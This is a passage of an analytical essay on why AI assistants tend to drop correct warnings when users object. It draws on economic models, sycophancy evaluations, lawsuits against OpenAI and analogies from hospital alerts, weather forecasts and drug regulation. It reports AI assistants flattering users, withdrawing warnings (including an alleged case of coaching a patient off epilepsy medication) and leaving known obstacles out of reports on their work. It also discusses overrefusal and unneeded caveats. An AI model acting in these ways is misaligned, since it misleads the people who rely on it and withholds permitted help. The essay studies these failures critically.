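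Suppose an OpenAI team could spend a week preventing either two cases where the AI argues wrongly or six where it wrongly drops a warning. At the reporting rates in the first example, preventing the wrong arguments would remove 1.2 complaints, and preventing the dropped warnings would remove 0.3. A team judged by complaints would spend all its time on wrong arguments, although working on dropped warnings would prevent three times as many errors.

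Holmström and Milgrom also work out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task when it can't measure the other one at all. With two tasks, the best reward is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The fraction C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the effort taken from the unmeasured task for each extra unit spent on the measured one. If every extra hour on complaints takes half an hour from work on capitulation, and an hour on capitulation is worth twice as much as an hour on complaints, the result is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The company should then not reward falling complaints at all, and would do better to find a way of measuring capitulation.

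In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers may put in some effort without being paid for it, so they won't necessarily ignore what goes unmeasured. The team that objected to HH seems to have made this kind of effort, but the company had no number to weigh against the A/B results.

*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news article by Губайловский, describes Stanford research that fits the prediction. The research looked at how known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models almost never invent references, but they have become more likely to agree with users. Invented references are easy to catch because a reader or a program can search for them and find nothing. They may also be easier to fix, for example by giving the model a search tool, so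 the difference may not necessarily come from where developers put their effort.

### Agreeing with customers to seem reliable

Holmström and Milgrom's model explains neglect. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains why an information source might gain by telling customers what they already believe, even if they want the truth. People who can't check a report judge its source partly by how plausible the report seems, which depends on their beliefs.

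Suppose the landlord is 70% sure that his clause is valid. He thinks his assistant is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or ordinary, meaning right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, his estimate that the assistant is excellent rises from 50% to 53% if it calls the clause valid, and falls to 44% if it calls the clause void. This update is reasonable, not vain, because an excellent assistant is more likely than an ordinary one to agree with a belief that is probably true.

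When an ordinary assistant's evidence points to a void clause, the landlord's 70% and the assistant's own accuracy imply a 63% probability that the clause is void. If the landlord never learns the truth, the assistant looks better by calling the clause valid. If he always learns it, a right answer raises his estimate of the assistant to 56% and a wrong one lowers it to zero. His estimate then averages 35% if the assistant reports the evidence honestly and 20% if it agrees with him. With these numbers, honesty makes the assistant look better only if the landlord has at least a 38% chance of finding out.

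Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less slant where the truth soon comes out, as it does with weather forecasts. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that agreed with a wrong date would not benefit for long, because anyone can check the year at once. But the landlord's chance of learning about the deposit clause is probably far below 38%.

If a company keeps the versions of an assistant that users rate as more reliable, the assistant can come to slant its answers toward what users believe, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. It can also slant them more precisely than a newspaper can, because each user who objects says what he believes, while a newspaper has to guess what its readers believe on average.

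In the model, competition can reduce slant because a rival's report may reveal the truth. Competition helps only if the landlord asks a second assistant, and he has little reason to do that after winning the argument.

### What developers now measure

Since 2025, developers have published more figures that don't depend on complaints. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy with the main model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests. These large improvements run against the trend in the Stanford research, though the two may define sycophancy differently. A single score also can't show how much of the drop came from less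 flattery and how much from keeping right answers after pushback.

Anthropic tests whether Claude corrects a user whose question rests on a false premise. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded 77.2% of the time and Claude Mythos 80%. The test comes close to measuring whether a model gives a correction in the first place, which is a separate question from whether it keeps the correction when the user objects.

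The nearest common measure of how often a model argues wrongly is overrefusal, the rate at which it turns down harmless requests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that Anthropic's automated audit tracks both overrefusal and sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". But an assistant can answer every harmless request and still wrongly insist that the year is 2022. To compare the two errors directly, a developer would have to dispute both correct and mistaken warnings from the model and report how often it keeps each kind.

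*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 models withdrew a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break down the results of this experiment by model, so customers can't use it to choose an assistant, and no company loses customers by doing badly.

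Hands-on testers still find problems that scores can miss. Opus 4.7 scored about the same on sycophancy as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet Anthropic's expert testers reported that it was prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o rollback, a finding like that could be enough to stop a launch.

Some newer tests look for omissions directly. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's tests found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This leaves the user in much the same position as the landlord whose revised lease comes back without the note about the deposit, though it isn't wrongful capitulation, because it can happen without anyone objecting.

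## Who can be held liable for a wrong warning or a withdrawn one

Lawsuits come long after user ratings, but one can cost a developer more than thousands of cancelled subscriptions. People mostly sue over serious harm, even if the conversation was pleasant, so liability could make up for some of what complaints miss, but only if the person harmed can win.

### Suing over a withdrawn warning

Suppose the Massachusetts tenant goes to court after all, and the landlord has to pay her $6,000 in a dispute over a $2,000 deposit. He finds the old conversation, sees that the assistant's warning was right, and sues the developer for the money. In a negligence claim, he must show that the developer owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused his loss.

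The duty is uncertain because US courts are reluctant to compensate people for carelessness that costs them money but doesn't injure them or damage their property. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, a business that carelessly gives people false information for their transactions can be liable if they were justified in relying on it. The developer would reply that the landlord had agreed not to rely on the assistant alone. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI's terms of use, in which users agree not to treat output as "a sole source of truth or factual information".

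A false answer doesn't prove a breach either, since even a careful developer's assistant makes mistakes. The withdrawn warning helps the landlord because it shows that the assistant stated the law correctly, then changed its answer after a reply that contained no legal information. He could call an expert to testify that developers know assistants tend to do this and can test for it.

But the same warning weakens his case on causation. He wanted the clause before he opened the chat, and he argued for it after reading that it was unlawful, so the developer can say that he would have used it anyway. Even if a court accepts that the retraction changed his mind, it may find him partly at fault for not checking. He would recover $3,600 if he were found 40% at fault and, in many states, nothing if he were found more than half at fault.

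The tenant would find it even harder to sue the developer, because she never used the assistant or relied on anything it wrote. She also has a much simpler claim against the landlord.

### Suing over a wrong warning

If the flat is in a state without such a rule and the landlord obeys the mistaken warning, causation is easy to prove, because the conversation and the lease show that he did what the assistant told him to do. But he loses almost nothing. He opens a separate account and pays the tenant perhaps $40 a year in interest he doesn't owe. If he ignores the warning, as an annoyed user may well do, he loses only the time he spent arguing.

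A wrong warning can do serious harm when the user follows it. Suppose an assistant kept insisting that a patient's blood thinner was dangerous, and he gave in, stopped taking it and had a stroke. His claim could be stronger than the landlord's, because he had objected to the advice and nobody could say that stopping the drug was his own idea.

Users probably complain when an AI wrongly insists on a warning, but they usually have little to sue over. Few complain when it wrongly drops one, although doing so occasionally causes a large loss. Lawsuits should therefore offset part of the bias in ratings, at least where the harm is severe.

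### Two rulings on false answers

Two well-known cases concern false answers from chatbots, though in neither did a chatbot stick to a mistaken warning after a user objected. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, after a death in the family, that he could book a flight and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, ruled this out. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that he could have read the policy page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

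That reasoning would help the landlord, who also relied on a chatbot's answer. But Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares, so a customer had good reason to trust it. The developer of a general assistant doesn't write deposit law. Moffatt also hadn't first received the right answer and argued against it, as the landlord had.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued for defamation. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's disclaimers. The journalist hadn't believed it and soon found out it was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any damage.

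The journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document from a link. ChatGPT warned him that it couldn't open links, then produced a summary anyway. The court still counted that warning in OpenAI's favour. This gives some support to the idea that an early warning protects a company whatever the assistant does next. However, the ruling comes from one trial court and concerned a reader who had stayed sceptical. A user who believed an assistant that withdrew its warning would be in a different position.

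### The duty to warn and its side effect

Most of the claims against ChatGPT's maker rest on product liability. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* lists three grounds on which a maker can be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness: a manufacturing defect, a design defect and a failure to warn.

A failure to warn, in this sense, concerns what the company tells people about its product. For ChatGPT, the missing warning could be a notice that it tends to agree with users who are wrong. The assistant's warning about the lease is part of the product's output, so a tendency to withdraw such warnings would be a design defect, if it is a defect at all.

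The duty to warn tends to produce too many warnings. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting them made it not reasonably safe. After an accident, a lawyer can nearly always think of a warning that might have prevented it and would have cost almost nothing to print. A customer who stopped reading a crowded label, or gave up something harmless because of it, rarely has a claim, so adding the warning is usually legally safer for the maker.

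Judges have recognized that adding a warning can do harm. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected a burned worker's argument that propane cylinders needed more detailed warnings, noting that every extra item on a label weakens the others. In *Dowhal v. SmithKline Beecham* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that federal rules blocked an extra warning on nicotine patches, a warning that might have led pregnant women to keep smoking instead.

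Unlike a label, however, an assistant can withdraw a warning during a conversation. It could begin with as many caveats as a medicine leaflet and still drop the important one as soon as the user objects, so over-warning and wrongful capitulation can occur in the same conversation.

### Is a chatbot's agreeableness a defect?

The first question is whether a court will treat the chatbot as a product. If it does, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a well-developed set of rules applies that some lawyers call "highly punitive".

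In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. According to Mondaq, that ruling left open whether the chatbot was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* reports a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design rather than from ideas or expression. According to Chambers, courts now consider whether each particular feature works like something that product liability already covers.

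A withdrawn warning is hard to classify as either expression or design. A court could easily call the statement "The clause is standard in residential leases" expression, but the assistant's tendency to give way to any user who objects looks more like design. To sue over that tendency, the landlord would need evidence of how the assistant treats other users, because one retraction might just be a mistake.

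A claim of negligent undertaking may fit better. It applies when someone voluntarily starts protecting another person, does it carelessly, and leaves that person worse off. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside defective design and failure to warn. An assistant that spots an unlawful clause has started to protect the landlord. If it then retracts the warning, he may be worse off than if it had never mentioned the deposit, because he is now surer of the clause. But if courts accepted this argument, developers would have a reason to make assistants that never volunteer a warning.

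### What the suits against OpenAI allege

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known of these cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* lists defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025), they allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o knowing that some of its features, including "a sycophantic level of validation", would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards.

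OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors going back several years. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* adds that OpenAI partly blamed the harm on his "failure to heed warnings" and claimed that he had tried to get around the safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

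Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. A count of the times ChatGPT recommended help leaves out what it wrote in between, and the parents' case is largely about those other messages. No court has decided whether the recommendations or the other messages mattered more.

Other families have filed suits similar to *Raine*. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 of the cases, including *Raine*, on 3 February and paused them until a judge could be assigned to the whole group. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested it allege that ChatGPT fostered dependency through several features, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases share the question of whether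 GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew, is a defective product.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October. Two days earlier, the attorneys general of eight states had sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs and lead to harmful medical advice, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The states rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance, and seek both penalties and changes to the product. Such cases can become very expensive. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had just agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

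All these allegations were still unproven in late October 2026. No ruling on the merits of the coordinated cases had been reported, nor had a trial date.

### The case closest to a withdrawn warning

Most of these suits concern emotional validation, which is quite different from a dropped warning about a lease. A suit of 27 October 2026 is closer to that case. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT helped her plan to come off her medication without telling her doctors, and that she died as a result.

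Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that ChatGPT advised the woman to see a doctor but within hours replaced that advice with praise for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". She raised worries about the plan at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to speak to a medical professional, but in many chats it reassured her instead.

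If the reports are accurate, ChatGPT gave sound advice and then stopped giving it. The reports don't show that Wan had objected to the advice, so this may not be wrongful capitulation in the strict sense. She had also said she was afraid of the plan, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that she simply overrode a warning. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* appeared, but a spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

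The parents' lawyers say OpenAI's published rules for its models prove that the company knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for medication. According to IBTimes UK, the rules don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they give the guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a further allegation, that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a license. If a court held an assistant to a professional's standard, user pressure would be a poor excuse for dropping a warning. A lawyer who told the landlord that his clause was void, then took it back because "everyone uses it", would have little defence to a malpractice claim.

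### Where liability pushes developers

The suits against OpenAI suggest that giving way does not protect a company from liability. The families and the states attack ChatGPT for agreeing too much, and none of the claims described here is about an assistant that stuck to a mistaken warning, so a lawyer advising OpenAI in 2026 would be unlikely to recommend a more agreeable model. Giving way may still help the company's defense, because the user makes the final choice and the company can blame him for it. When the assistant insists and is wrong, the company has nobody else to blame. The lease case partly supports this reasoning, since the landlord's own arguing would count against him.

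Liability may also fill assistants' answers with warnings, as it did product labels. Some remedies that plaintiffs want would have this effect, such as the warnings about psychological dependency that the Raines ask for. A ban on prescription advice might have saved Bowen Wan, but it would also stop an assistant from answering a routine question about a missed dose, and the people left without an answer would have no legal claim.

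But caveats can drive away an assistant's customers, which a crowded label rarely does for a product. OpenAI released the less preachy GPT-5.3 Instant while *Raine* was pending, so fear of being sued evidently didn't outweigh users' complaints, at least about caveats OpenAI considered unnecessary.

A company might try to satisfy both its lawyers and its users by having the assistant warn once and then yield. This puts a warning on record and lets the user get his way. OpenAI used such a record in its answer in *Raine*, but it cited more than 100 directions to seek help, so the case can't show whether one warning would be enough.

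We can roughly estimate whether this policy lowers liability. Suppose 1,000 users want to do something dangerous and would argue with a correct warning. The figures below are invented, and the average payout accounts for cases where a suit fails or nobody sues.

| What the assistant does | Users harmed | Average payout for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 10 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
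| Warns once, then gives way | 10 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Warns and holds to it | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

Warning once and then yielding costs the company much less in liability than never warning, because the company can blame the user for ignoring the warning. Holding firm costs even less, because it persuades some users and leaves the others with a weaker claim. If liability were the only cost, the company would hold firm. It would yield only if holding firm lost it more than $300 of business per disputed warning. Liability and user ratings together therefore best explain the policy of warning once and then yielding.

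The $40,000 figure is also doubtful because it assumes that courts will give the company credit for a warning its own assistant took back. Under the Restatement (Third), a warning is no substitute for a safer design when one was reasonable. A plaintiff could use the first warning as proof that a safer design was reasonable, since the assistant had already given the right answer and only had to stick to it. If juries found a retraction worse than silence and the average payout rose to $120,000, warning once would cost $1.2 million and become the worst policy in the table.

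A company's liability probably depends on how its assistant gives way. If the assistant says, "It's your decision, but I still think this clause is unlawful," it keeps the warning and leaves the choice to the user. This justified persistence should protect the company about as well as a longer argument would. Replying "You're right, the clause is fine" withdraws the warning, so a company that wants only a good record has no reason to prefer that reply.

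### What the chat log can prove

An AI assistant's advice usually leaves a record unless the user deletes the conversation, whereas a doctor's advice over the phone may leave none. After a death, relatives and lawyers can read the warning, the objection and the retraction in order. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* (2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT, which contained information that her death certificate could not.

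Both sides can use chat logs as evidence. OpenAI complained that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, according to LexisNexis (2025). If an AI had withdrawn a warning, the plaintiff would quote the retraction and the company would quote the warning, so a judge would need to see both.

A single log still can't prove that a model regularly drops warnings. A plaintiff needs many users' conversations to show that, and courts can order a company to produce them. In a copyright suit by newspapers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with the users' identities removed, and she refused to reconsider (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) covers the second ruling). Lawyers in a product case could ask for a similar sample and have experts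 look for withdrawn warnings, which would reveal more about the developer's errors than its complaint records do.

None of this helps the landlord much. If he has a 30% chance of recovering $3,600 after the deduction for his own fault, his claim is worth $1,080, which wouldn't pay for a lawyer and an expert on language models. The tenant's missing interest is worth far less. Moffatt did win a small sum, but in a small-claims tribunal and with a simple case, because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page. The landlord would have to explain why an assistant changed its answer.

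He would also have to think of suing, and users tend to blame themselves when an agreeable assistant misleads them. People open the logs when somebody has died or lost a great deal, so liability raises d_C mostly for the worst cases. A developer that responded only to lawsuits might train its assistant to keep its warnings about medication and self-harm when users object, but still let it drop warnings about leases.

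State attorneys general can avoid part of this problem because they can sue over a practice without waiting for each user to notice a loss. But so far they too have concentrated on the most serious harms.

### Europe's new rules and the attorneys general's letter

Claims should become easier to prove in the European Union under its new product liability law, Directive 2024/2853. The law covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would be excessively difficult to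 prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The company can rebut these presumptions.

For a withdrawn warning, the most useful evidence would probably be the developer's own tests of how often its model backs down when users are wrong. A developer that had never run such tests would have little to disclose, but also little evidence to rebut a presumption against it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a European landlord with a void clause. Courts can also reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so a defendant could again argue that the user overrode a warning.

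A wrong answer may not count as a defect, either. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held under the old directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive doesn't treat information as a product. European claimants, like American ones, will probably have a stronger case if they challenge an assistant's tendency to give way to users rather than a single wrong answer.

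In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted independent auditors to test models for these outputs before release, and companies to notify users who had received harmful ones. The letter isn't binding and mainly concerned mental health and children, but such notices could also help with smaller harms, as in the lease case. If the developer told the landlord that its assistant had wrongly withdrawn a warning about his deposit clause, he could move the money into a proper account before the tenant left.

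## Fields where missing warnings go unseen and fields where they are punished

Hospitals, weather forecasters and drug regulators gave warnings long before AI assistants did, and they too can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. When they miss one, usually nobody has talked them out of a warning, so the error isn't wrongful capitulation. But these fields have long records of which errors people notice, and sometimes people notice the missed danger rather than the false alarm.

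### Hospital alerts that stopped

Many hospitals keep patient records in software that alerts doctors, for example when a test is due. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults in these alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disturbs the thyroid. The software was supposed to remind doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their reminders still appeared. New patients had the new code, but their reminders were not due until they had taken the drug for a year.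 The number of reminders therefore did not change at first, then slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 Wright happened to use this reminder as an example while demonstrating the software, and it did not appear. The hospital fixed it the next day.

Another reminder told doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions to the reminder for the child's gender and smoking status but didn't enter any values for them. The software treated the conditions as never met, so the reminder stopped. It came back 850 days later, when someone removed the conditions without recording the change.

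The other two faults produced false alerts. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed recommendations for mammograms and Pap smears. In the last case, a drug database failed after a restart, and the software began advising doctors to prescribe antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, to heart patients who were already taking them.

| Alert | Duration | Estimated alerts missing or added | How the fault came to light |
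|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Over three years | 9,774 missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test | 850 days | 176,708 missing | Researchers graphed old alert data |
| All alerts, after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 added | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 added | Users reported it almost immediately |

The number of patients affected is smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient. The comparison is also a little unfair to the users, because the lead fault removed about 208 alerts a day while the antiplatelet fault added about 3,700, and the false alerts were easier to notice for that reason alone. Still, the lead fault removed more than twice as many alerts in total as the antiplatelet fault added, and the researchers found it only by reviewing old data.

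Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven (93%) had seen at least one alert malfunction, and about two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The officers answered an invitation on a professional mailing list, so they may not be typical. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* later reported 68 cases from 14 sites across the United States, so the problem was not limited to Brigham.

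The 93% covers both missing and false alerts. Asked how they found the faults, 24 of the 29 officers mentioned reports from users, and only 6 mentioned reviewing data on how the alerts performed. Since users are less likely to report a missing alert than a false one, the survey probably undercounts missing alerts.

Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions when the hospital's safety leaders and software developers mostly did not.

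### Counting alerts to find the missing ones

A doctor can't easily see that a reminder is missing from one patient's record, but a computer can count how often the reminder appears across the whole hospital. To estimate the missing alerts, Wright and colleagues took the days when an alert was working and fitted a straight-line trend, with an adjustment for weekends:

expected alerts on day t = a + b·t + c·w

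Here a is the starting level, b is the change per day, and c is the difference at weekends, when w is 1 instead of 0. The number of missing alerts is the expected total for the period of the fault minus the actual total. For the thyroid reminder, the formula predicted 33,293 alerts and the software showed 23,519, so about 29% were missing.

Anyone watching the daily count would have spotted the lead fault within days, because the alerts fell from about 200 a day to none. The thyroid fault would have been much harder to catch because the alerts declined so slowly. A program that compared each week with the week before would probably have missed it. The program would have needed to compare the alerts with a longer trend, or with the number of patients taking amiodarone.

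Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, applied this kind of check to 226 alerts over five years. They looked at graphs and used statistical process control, which flags counts outside their normal range. They found 21 suspicious patterns in about 8,300 monthly counts. Four were real faults, eight were false leads, and the researchers couldn't classify the other nine. The method raises false alarms, but it leaves few enough patterns for a person to investigate.

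An AI developer could count how often its assistant keeps a warning about tenants' deposits after the user objects. A sudden fall after an update would be worth investigating, though it could also mean that the assistant had become better at admitting mistakes. If the assistant had always dropped too many correct warnings, the count would not fall.

### False alarms and misses in an experiment

Some complaints about false alarms may be justified. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared false alarms with missed warnings in an experiment later published as a journal article in 2007. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

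One group had no alarm. Another had a perfect alarm, which sounded for all 40 failures and never otherwise. A third group's alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures but never sounded falsely. The last group's alarm sounded for every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake their alarm would make.

| Alarm | Accuracy in spotting failures (d′, higher is better) | Average response time |
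|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Misses failures | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Sounds falsely | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The students with false alarms did worst, and they would have done better with no alarm. Even when their alarm was right, they took 1.69 seconds to respond because they had learned to check before believing it. Students whose alarm missed some failures but gave no false alarms took 0.37 seconds. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of the Brigham study, similarly notes that irrelevant alerts contribute to alert fatigue.

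An assistant that often insists when it is wrong could have the same effect, by teaching users to ignore its correct warnings. Its insistence is therefore a real problem, even if users' complaints exaggerate it relative to the problem of dropping warnings it should have kept.

The students whose alarm missed failures caught about 95% of those failures themselves. People can evidently deal with missing warnings when they know to expect them and soon learn of each mistake. The screen flashed green or red after every 30-second trial to show whether the student had responded correctly, but the landlord gets no such signal.

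Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage partly because they are easier to notice. An operator can detect a false alarm immediately, but may notice a miss only at the end of the trial, if at all. The study didn't test this explanation. It also can't show which error matters more where a miss could kill someone, because it had only about eight students in each group and only a performance bonus was at stake.

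### Forecasters who overstate the chance of rain

With weather forecasts, people resent a missing warning more than an unneeded one. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) excerpts an article in which the statistician Nate Silver argues that people don't mind a nice day after a forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. According to Silver, commercial forecasters therefore overstate the chance of rain. *Best Sellers* (2019), from the forecast-checking company ForecastWatch, gives the same explanation for this "wet bias". ForecastWatch's founder, Eric Floehr, supplied Silver with accuracy figures.

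Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, measured the bias at 42 places in the United States over 14 months in 2004–2006. The Weather Channel gave a same-day 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those days, or about 270. Forecasts of 40% to 90% were accurate. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a company that wants to avoid angry viewers, because rain surprises people mainly when the forecast chance was low.

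Bickel and Kim, however, suggest that the bias came from the channel's software. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the percentages themselves, which a program adjusted to match. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry and apparently treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. For same-day forecasts, the bias was 8.6 percentage points in the warm half of the year and 2.9 in the cool half. That difference could arise because people make more outdoor plans in summer, but summer showers may also be harder to predict, so it doesn't settle what caused the bias.

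In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim repeated the check with data from 734 weather stations in 2008–2010. In the warm months, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by only 0.6 points, down from 6.4 in the earlier study. In the cool months, the bias rose from 1.4 to 3.2 points. Viewers presumably still hated being caught in unexpected rain, so their anger can't have made a large warm-month bias unavoidable.

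The government's National Weather Service erred slightly the other way, understating the chance of rain the next day by 1.7 points in the cool months and 3.0 in the warm ones. Part of this may be because its website usually doesn't display chances below 20%, and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

The studies contain one clear case of a forecaster changing a number because of how people would react. The Weather Channel avoided giving a 50% chance of rain in its longer-range forecasts because it believed viewers would take that to mean it didn't know.

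### Dangerous drugs and delayed ones

Drug regulators also have more reason to fear a missing warning than a false alarm. A regulator that holds back a drug is in effect warning that the drug may be unsafe or useless, so approving a harmful drug is like failing to warn, and delaying a good one is like raising a false alarm.

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Most were outside the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up the drug's approval. Newspapers could identify and photograph the victims. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe.

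In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure how much the law harmed patients. He found that the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half, saw little sign that the drugs kept out were mainly useless, and concluded that the law did more harm than good. Someone who dies while a useful drug is still under review appears to have died of the disease. Even the family can't know whether the drug would have saved that person, so the number of victims of delay can only be estimated statistically.

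Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested part of this argument in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much of the American decline therefore had other causes, and Peltzman probably blamed the law for too much of it.

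Later evidence still suggests that delay can do more harm than haste. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers and work faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

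People harmed by delay can sometimes see what it is doing to them. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew they were dying and knew which drugs they were waiting for, so they could complain while faster access might still help them. The FDA later created quicker routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

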